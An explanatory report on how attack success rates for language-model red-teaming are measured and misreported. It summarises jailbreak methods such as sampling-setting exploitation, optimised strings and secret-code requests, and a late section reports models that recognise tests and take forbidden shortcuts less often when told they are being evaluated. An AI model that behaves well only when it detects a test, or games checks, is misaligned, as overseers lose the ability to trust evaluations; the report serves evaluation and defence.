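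Two rates can be compared only if their estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate) are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three. This doesn't show that the new drug is better, since fewer patients survive three years than two on any treatment. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but they would still measure survival over different periods.

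### How repeated attempts raise the rate

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts are allowed, because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth.

Suppose each attempt at a goal has a probability *p* of succeeding. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is:

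P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

In each row, the model and the attack stay the same and only the number of attempts changes. For the middle row, a tester could report a success rate anywhere from 1% to 98%, depending on the number of attempts. The formula doesn't hold for an adaptive campaign, because its attempts aren't independent.

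A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successful would count about 40% of goals as met after 50 attempts at each, even if no attack worked.

### 89% against 31%

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string of characters, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

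Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. GCG optimised its string over 500 steps and then collected a single response. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG's 31% is the share for which its one response did. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time.

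GCG might still be the weaker attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that tries 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced along the way and counts a request as successful if any worked. When they reran the Generation Exploitation experiment, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, which is lower than the 31% for GCG in a separate experiment.

Success rates measured with different numbers of attempts can still be compared if the lower rate came from more attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that a single prompt injection succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. More attempts could only have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, which was 20.0% with 15. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the extra attempts favoured the attack that came out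 ahead.

Attack success rates are directly comparable only if the other test conditions also match. Anthropic took its injections from a public contest and cautions against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's result directly with those of the other models, because contestants had developed their attacks partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Asking the same question 50 times

If repeated attempts alone can raise a success rate so much, some elaborate attacks may succeed mainly because of them. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the questions from *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*. In that paper, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attacks on eight models, using 160 questions that they considered forbidden. They also asked each question once without any attack, as a baseline. Llama 2 7B Chat, which they called the most secure of the models, had the lowest baseline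 rate, 31%. The best attack raised its rate to 88%.

Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model the same 160 questions, unaltered, 50 times each, with the randomness set high. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. Only one of the 17 attacks had scored higher on this model. The second-best attack, Generation Exploitation, scored 72% and also works by asking an unaltered question many times.

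They warn that the 83% and the 88% are not directly comparable because the judges were different. The work by Nguyen and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They asked a version of the same model 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, at a common default level of randomness, the success rate depended on the judge:

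| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues' classifier | 80% |
| Language model with a rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the answers that passed the weaker tests were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier that gave 80% here, and greater randomness makes incoherent answers more likely. Their 83% may therefore be much higher than the share of questions that got a useful answer.

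Even so, a rise from zero to about 42% without any attack is large. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a new attack and counts the best of many attempts show that it beats simply repeating the unaltered request, since a single unaltered request is too weak a baseline.

### The same average, different goals

The formula works for one goal at a time, but a published rate is usually an average over many goals. Two models could each have an average success rate of 10% per attempt across ten goals. On the first, every goal has a 10% chance, so an attacker who makes 50 attempts at each will almost certainly achieve all ten. On the second, one goal succeeds every time and the other nine never do, so the attacker will achieve only one, even after 5,000 attempts at each.

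Real results fall between these extremes. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on its agent, and the average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each task. Putting 57% into the formula gives almost 100% for 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

Anthropic's system card reports attack success rates per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario against Opus 5 running without additional safeguards. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when the model was writing code and in 0.54% when the model was operating a computer's graphical interface. But the coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while those on the graphical interface all came from one scenario out of 14. A developer would probably repair the weakness in that one scenario first and look for a broader fix for the 13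 coding scenarios.

The spread of difficulty also explains a result in the rerun of Huang and colleagues' experiment. Raising the randomness barely changed the success rate for single responses, except at the highest levels, but it greatly increased the rate for the best of 49. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for single responses. Over 49 attempts, however, a small chance on each attempt becomes a large chance of succeeding at least once.

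An attack that looks weaker after one attempt can therefore overtake another after several. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that random changes to a prompt's text succeeded less often than a rival attack on GPT-4.1 mini at the first attempt, but more often within 15. They also give a formula for predicting the rate after *N* attempts from the rate after a smaller number, *n*:

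rate(*N*) = 1 − (1 − rate(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Here *α* describes how the goals differ in difficulty, and it is small when many of them almost never succeed. If 60% of goals have succeeded after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 attempts for an *α* of 0.4, but 68% for an *α* of 0.1. When Feng and colleagues estimated *α* from 100 attempts per goal, their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by less than two percentage points on average. The formula assumes that every goal has some chance of success, however small, so its predictions could be wrong if a model's defences make some goals impossible.

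### The best setting, the average setting or any setting

Many attacks have adjustable settings, so researchers also have to choose how to count results across settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a secret code and then makes the harmful request in that code. They ran each version on Mistral-7B with 100 requests. The best version succeeded on 81% of the requests, the average version on 16%, and every request succeeded with at least one version.

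The 100% figure is the one a developer needs to know what a persistent attacker could achieve, while the 81% describes an attacker who already knows the best version. The 16% average is harder to interpret because it depends on how many poor versions the researchers included. Thirty of the 36 versions scored 28% or less, and leaving some of those out would have raised the average without changing the attack.

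*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a request counts only if all *K* attempts succeed. The probability of that is *p*^*K*, which falls as attempts are added. An attack that works 90% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it would succeed in all ten only 35% of the time. This rule is suited to measuring how dependable an attack is, but a bank worried about a single leak of customer data should count a request if any attempt succeeds.

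### Requests that are not harmful

A success rate can be misleading because of what is in the test set, as well as how researchers count successes. Llama 2's 31% baseline in the study by Chu and colleagues is surprisingly high, given that Nguyen and colleagues recorded no successes with single requests from AdvBench.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 questions and found many of them harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another about the subscription model of adult websites. The researchers also compared the ten questions about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy from around the time of the study. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving the details it would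 need to do it. Llama 3 refused the one question where complying would clearly have broken the policy.

Chu and colleagues had two people check that every question violated its category. But the categories came from a policy the researchers had compiled from five companies' rules, and a question can fit a category called "political activities" without asking for anything those companies forbid. Attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chu and colleagues took this as a sign that OpenAI's explicit ban was not working, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

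The effect on the baseline is large. Averaged over the eight models, unaltered questions succeeded between 78% and 94% of the time in six of the 16 categories, including political activities, adult content and questions about disclosing the use of AI. No other category exceeded 34%. Since every category had ten questions, those six account for about three quarters of all baseline successes.

Harmless questions can also make attacks look weaker than they are. For hate and harassment, the average success rate rose from 6% without an attack to 38% with one, but for disclosing the use of AI it fell from 94% to 64%, probably because disguising an innocent question only makes it harder to understand. The overall average combines these effects. On Llama 3, the average attack scored 29%, ten points below the rate without an attack.

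Suppose a bank's assistant is tested with 100 requests, 30 of which ask for information on the bank's public website. The assistant answers all 30 and complies with seven of the other 70, which are harmful. Counting every answer as a successful attack gives a success rate of 37%, although only 10% of the harmful requests succeeded. If a fix blocks all seven, the rate will fall only to 30%, and the assistant could lower it further only by refusing questions it should answer.

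Comparisons between categories have a related problem, because nobody has made the questions equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a model a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. They consider the comparison reasonable if the questions in each category reflect what users ask. It would then show which kind of harmful request the model grants more often in ordinary use.

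### Finding failures and measuring them

Many red-teamers would reply that they aren't trying to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and write that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible and may reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. If one of the bank's testers gets another customer's account statement out of the assistant, and the bank confirms that the statement is real, the bank has something to repair, whether it took two attempts or 2,000.

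One real failure refutes a claim that the assistant never discloses customer data, but it can't show how often the assistant discloses it or whether last year's version was better.

The two aims also require different behaviour from testers. Someone looking for failures should follow hunches, drop approaches that don't work and keep trying where the model seems weak. The share of attempts that succeed then depends heavily on what the tester chose to try. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but it is hard to say what that percentage estimates, because contestants tried whatever they thought might win a prize. To measure a rate, testers have to fix the goals and the number of attempts in advance, which makes them less free to follow hunches.

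A team can search freely for attacks and then run a fixed test. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Anthropic's earlier description of red teaming as a qualitative method that can prepare for automated, quantitative tests. The bank's testers could spend their first week searching freely and their second running a fixed set of attacks based on what they found. Only the second week would produce a rate worth comparing with next year's, and next year's team would have to test under the same conditions.

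### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. Mistakes are then hard to correct afterwards, unless the researchers kept very detailed records. Combining their recommendations with those of Nguyen and colleagues and Maple and colleagues, a report should state:

- **The goals:** the full list of requests or, where publishing it would be dangerous, a description of it, with the reasons for considering each request harmful and the way the testers chose them.
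- **The success criterion:** what counts as a failure by the model, who or what judged the answers, and how often the judge was wrong for each model and each attack.
- **The unit:** whether the percentage refers to attempts or goals, and whether a goal counts after one success, after several, or only if every attempt succeeds.
- **The effort:** the number of attempts per goal, the rule for stopping, the help the attacker had from other models, and every setting tried, including those that did badly.
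- **The target:** the exact version of the model, its settings, and which safeguards were switched on.
- **The baseline:** how often the same requests succeed without an attack, given the same number of attempts.
- **The individual results:** the outcome of every attempt at every goal, so that other people can recalculate the rate by a different rule.

The bank might then report: "Testers made ten attack attempts through the chat window for each of 60 requests for a listed lending rule. For 12 requests, at least one attempt disclosed the rule, as the fraud investigator confirmed. Without an attack, ten attempts at each request disclosed the rule for two requests." The bank could compare this with the next version's result if the testers used the same requests, methods and number of attempts. With only 60 requests, though, a small difference might be due to chance.

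## How much a clean test result can show

If the bank's testers send the assistant 520 prompts and none of them extracts a lending rule, the attack success rate is 0%. The assistant could still have a flaw, since a model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would more often than not pass all 520. But the bank can calculate the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still be plausible.

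### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant fails on one prompt. It passes with probability 1 − *p*, and if the prompts are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the same limit for side effects that no patient has had. We can simplify it with natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who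 had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

For 520 clean prompts, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean prompts, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 0.57%, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the failure rate is below 0.57%.

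The 0.57% figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. For example, if one assistant passes all of 520 prompts and another passes all of 52, the limits are 0.57% and 5.6%. Choosing the assistant with the lower limit would select the better-tested one, which might not be the safer one. They recommend starting from an explicit prior belief, based on what is already known, and updating it with the test results. Even supposedly neutral priors give different estimates. After 520 clean prompts, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.10%.

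The limit also covers only failures that the judge detects. Wan and colleagues tested eight judges and found that the HarmBench classifier detected 27 of 48 successful attacks. If the bank's judge detected the same share, the upper limit on the real failure rate would be about 1% instead of 0.57%.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

A bank deciding whether to release its assistant wants to know how much a clean test should raise its confidence that the assistant is safe. Kaur (2026), who works for the security company APIsec, answers this with a likelihood ratio in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

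The likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, here that the model has an elevated failure rate and that it has an acceptable one. It is the probability of the test result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean result on *n* independent prompts:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^*n*

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence of acceptable risk, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim an improvement of that size. With 520 clean prompts and even odds beforehand, the results are:

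| Elevated rate | Chance of a clean sheet at that rate | Chance at half that rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of elevated risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

A model that fails once in 100 prompts would on average fail about five times in 520, so a test of that size with no failures is strong evidence against that rate. But models that fail once in 10,000 prompts and once in 20,000 would both probably pass, so the test is of little use for distinguishing between them.

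Using half the failure rate as the alternative matters for common failures. If a rate of 1 in 100 is instead compared with a model that never fails, the ratio falls from 0.07 to 0.005. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same change lowers the ratio only from 0.97 to 0.95, so the test is nearly worthless for rare failures under either assumption.

### How many prompts it takes

The same formula gives the number of clean prompts needed for a given amount of evidence. Kaur's figures again assume an acceptable rate of half the elevated one:

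| Elevated rate | To halve the odds of elevated risk | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth | For a model at the elevated rate to pass less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. That is plenty to detect failures that occur once in 100 prompts, but far too few to reliably detect those that occur once in 10,000.

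The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Starting from even odds, the regulator should wait until the odds of elevated risk have fallen to one in 100. This takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

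All the failure rates in these tables are assumptions. Kaur chose them using published estimates and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". Nobody has good figures for the rarest and most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons. A measured failure rate also depends on the scoring rule, because a stricter judge counts more answers as failures.

Kaur also assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. With that limit, a clean result couldn't even halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Computing costs don't explain the limit. AutoRISE's first run cost three cents per attempt, and at that price 921,028 attempts would cost about $28,000, half as much as a two-week round with the bank's four experts. Writing that many really different prompts would be much harder.

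Comparing two versions of a model takes more prompts than ruling out a high failure rate in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the bank needs about 3,679 prompts for each version, by Kaur's calculation. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur reports that at a failure rate of 1 in 100, finding no failures in 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding a single failure. The arithmetic is right but can mislead, because both results favour the acceptable model. One failure is still far fewer than the five or so that a model with that failure rate would produce.

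By Kaur's formulas, a single failure in 520 prompts counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 375. A clean result, with no failures, is stronger evidence than a single failure only if that rate is above about 1 in 750. A failure therefore counts against the model but is outweighed by a clean result only when the rate is between these two. For much rarer harms, a single failure roughly doubles the odds that the risk is elevated, while a clean result barely changes them.

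### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent. Test sets often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

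If the bank's 520 prompts are 52 ideas, each worded ten ways, and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. This reduces the effective sample size to about 274 and raises the upper limit from 0.57% to 1.1%. If the ten wordings always gave the same result, the 520 prompts would amount to only 52 trials, and the upper limit would be 5.6%.

Kaur cautions that the effective sample size is a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly, for instance with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. For the same 520 prompts and the same *ρ*, that model gives an upper limit of about 0.8%. The correction is smaller than the effective sample size suggests, but a bank that ignored it would still claim too much.

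Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. When Anthropic tested Claude 2 in 2023, it sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in total, and reported that four prompts had drawn an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. From this Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw such an answer. But the share of answers that are harmful is what matters to users, and the published figures don't include how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

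Even a huge set of independent prompts supports a limit only for prompts of the kind it contains, just as an attack success rate depends on its distribution of goals. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This gap between the benchmarks and ordinary use is perhaps to be expected, since the benchmark prompts are hostile. Whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks is unknown, because Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

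### Why a campaign counts once

According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts in one adaptive campaign has run one trial, because the prompts depend on one another. If the expert's basic idea is wrong, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial needs a different attacker, or a program given a new random starting point, and must not use anything learned in the first.

The bank's two security testers might each send 2,000 messages in two weeks. If they share what they find, that is one campaign, and the exact formula for a single clean trial gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance that another such campaign would succeed. Five separate campaigns without a success would lower the limit to 45%. Counting the 4,000 messages as independent trials would give a badly wrong limit of 0.07%. Kaur considers counting messages this way the most likely way for a tester to misuse these formulas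 to make a model look safe.

A campaign can still be as informative as thousands of fixed prompts, because a skilled attacker is much more likely to find a flaw if there is one. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so it fails against 10% of the unsafe models and 90% of the acceptable ones. One failed campaign therefore cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. At an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to cut the odds as much.

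### Methods that break everything, and positive controls

A high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack method a good test. If a method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, it fails against 10% of each, so neither failure nor success against the bank's assistant would change the odds that it is unsafe. If the method breaks 85% of acceptable models instead, one failed campaign cuts the odds only to two thirds of what they were, and even five separate failures lower them less than the single failed campaign in the previous example.

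The value of a failed attack therefore depends on two rates, and testers can estimate one of them with a *positive control*, a model known to have the flaw. The bank could make a copy of its assistant with the lending rules in its documents and no instruction to keep them secret, then have testers attack it without telling them whether it was the copy or the real assistant. If they couldn't get the rules out of the copy, their failure against the real assistant would mean very little. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, has a similar rule for trials that report no side effects. Reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

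A few runs on a positive control give only a rough estimate of how often testers would catch the flaw. If nine of ten campaigns break the flawed copy, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Suppose campaigns also succeed against 10% of acceptable models. A failed campaign would then cut the odds that a model is flawed to a ninth if the true success rate is 90%, but only by about half if it is 56%. An easy flaw also makes a poor control, because testers who can extract an unprotected document may still miss a subtler leak.

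The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, as Kaur acknowledges, because testers would need a model they already know is acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, which shows that they are good at breaking models but not how often they would break one whose safeguards were good enough. Kaur suggests assuming a cautiously high figure for this rate, which gives a minimum value for the evidence.

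### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, so it treats a prompt that nearly broke the model the same as one that had no chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the near misses to predict failures in a much larger number of queries. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

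1. **Measure each query's risk.** For each query in a sample, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This *elicitation probability* can be above zero even if every answer so far has been a refusal.
2. **Convert it to a score.** The score is −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability. It rises with *p* and makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
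3. **Fit a line to the extremes.** They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. **Extend the line.** The line gives the score to expect from the riskiest query in 10,000 or 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. The line means that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives a probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, and doing so again gives about 1.7% among 100,000.

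Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in up to 90,000 queries. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the scores instead of the extremes.

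The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of more than 3,000. Many of these larger errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

For most of the misuse tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific sentence, because they could calculate that without sampling thousands of answers, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts in that test were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

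The method also assumes that the sample and the later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The second assumption is a serious limitation for red teaming, because a fraud ring that finds a promising phrasing will develop it, and its next hundred queries won't resemble a random draw from the bank's sample. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas a popular chatbot answers billions. Jones and colleagues think the line can extend that far, but had no way to check.

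Small elicitation probabilities take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without any jailbreak. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when sampled once per request, and to 74% at least once when sampled 10,000 times. Some of the increase may come from the judge's false alarms, which accumulate over many answers. But with the same judge, the comparable figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, so false alarms can explain most of the 74% only if they were much more common on Llama's answers.

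Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling* to avoid taking 10,000 answers. They altered the model's internal calculations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that innocent changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

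Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, which the bank doesn't have. Its estimates can also become erratic or collapse if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original can produce, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, similarly reports that methods that search for dangerous inputs often find none for the rarest failures and return an estimate of zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort to partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

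A developer with many users can also use real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with one OpenAI model and had the next model write the following reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating with a calculator tool, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they were usually more accurate for misbehaviour whose rate changed substantially.

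Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 clean conversations. OpenAI has that many past conversations to draw on, but a bank testing its first assistant has none. The method also uses past conversations to forecast what ordinary users will encounter, so it won't cover a jailbreak invented since then.

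### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the model behaves in a test as it does in use, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests. Suppose an assistant recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those, but fails on 2% of all other prompts, including those in real use. Its failure rate in the test is 0.2%, so it has a 35% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below 0.58%, less than a third of the real figure. If it recognised every test prompt, it would pass a test of any length, and adding prompts would lower the calculated limit without making it more accurate.

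The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which a model considered, in 96% of cases, whether it was being evaluated.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. cheema (2026) complains in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests but gives almost no estimate of how much this changes their behaviour. A tester would need that estimate to correct an upper limit.

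A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger cue than most tests contain.

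Test recognition also makes positive controls less reliable. Kaur points out that if the real model behaves differently in tests but the flawed copy doesn't, testers will break the copy more easily and overrate their method. More realistic prompts partly help. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, their models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in actual use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

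Whether a model can recognise a test probably matters less for jailbreaks than for misbehaviour that needs no attacker. A criminal's request for lending rules may look as much like a test as a red-teamer's, and the model's caution would then protect the bank in both cases. But an agent that cheats only when it detects no sign of a check could pass the bank's tests and then cheat on ordinary work, which doesn't look like a test.

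## Why so few data exist and what would supply them

Large developers have attacked their own language models since about 2022. Cui and colleagues attribute the lack of statistics on red teaming to the methods being new, but this explains less every year. Developers presumably keep records of what their testers tried, what worked and what was repaired, but they publish little of this. Outsiders who try to gather their own data can lose their accounts. Nobody seems to have measured whether red-teamed models cause less harm.

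### Failures without a total

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six early exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic, and the public event at DEF CON. They found no standard for what to report. Organisers published specific examples of harmful output from only three of the six, and released all the attacks from only one, Anthropic's exercise with crowdworkers. None gave the full cost. All six exercises exposed problems, but none led to a decision to hold a model back. Companies often described their fixes so vaguely that outsiders could not tell whether the problems were gone. Feffer and colleagues found these cases through public reports and news stories, which leave out companies that published nothing, so general practice may have been worse.

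Two years later, Kaur did a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models. Only one result included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. It is almost certainly the Claude 2 result of four prompts out of 328, since that model's card was among the nine documents. None of the documents reported how strongly the results for related prompts were correlated.

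Without the number of trials, nobody can calculate how high the failure rate might still be after a test finds no failures. Developers can publish this number, as Anthropic did for the coding scenarios in its tests of Claude Opus 5.

Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for each kind of harm and argues that developers already have the data to fill it in. This seems optimistic. For example, one entry is how often the testers' method breaks an acceptable model, which developers have no easy way to measure. A developer could start by publishing four numbers it certainly has: how many prompts it used, how many answers it sampled for each, how many prompts drew a harmful answer, and how many answers were harmful. It should also publish the testers' instructions, because Feffer and colleagues consider results uninterpretable without them.

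### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to withhold some of this material, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak. In the 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues found that organisers feared giving attackers ideas and considered national security findings too sensitive to release without an agreed procedure. The reviewers also thought that releasing everything could overwhelm readers.

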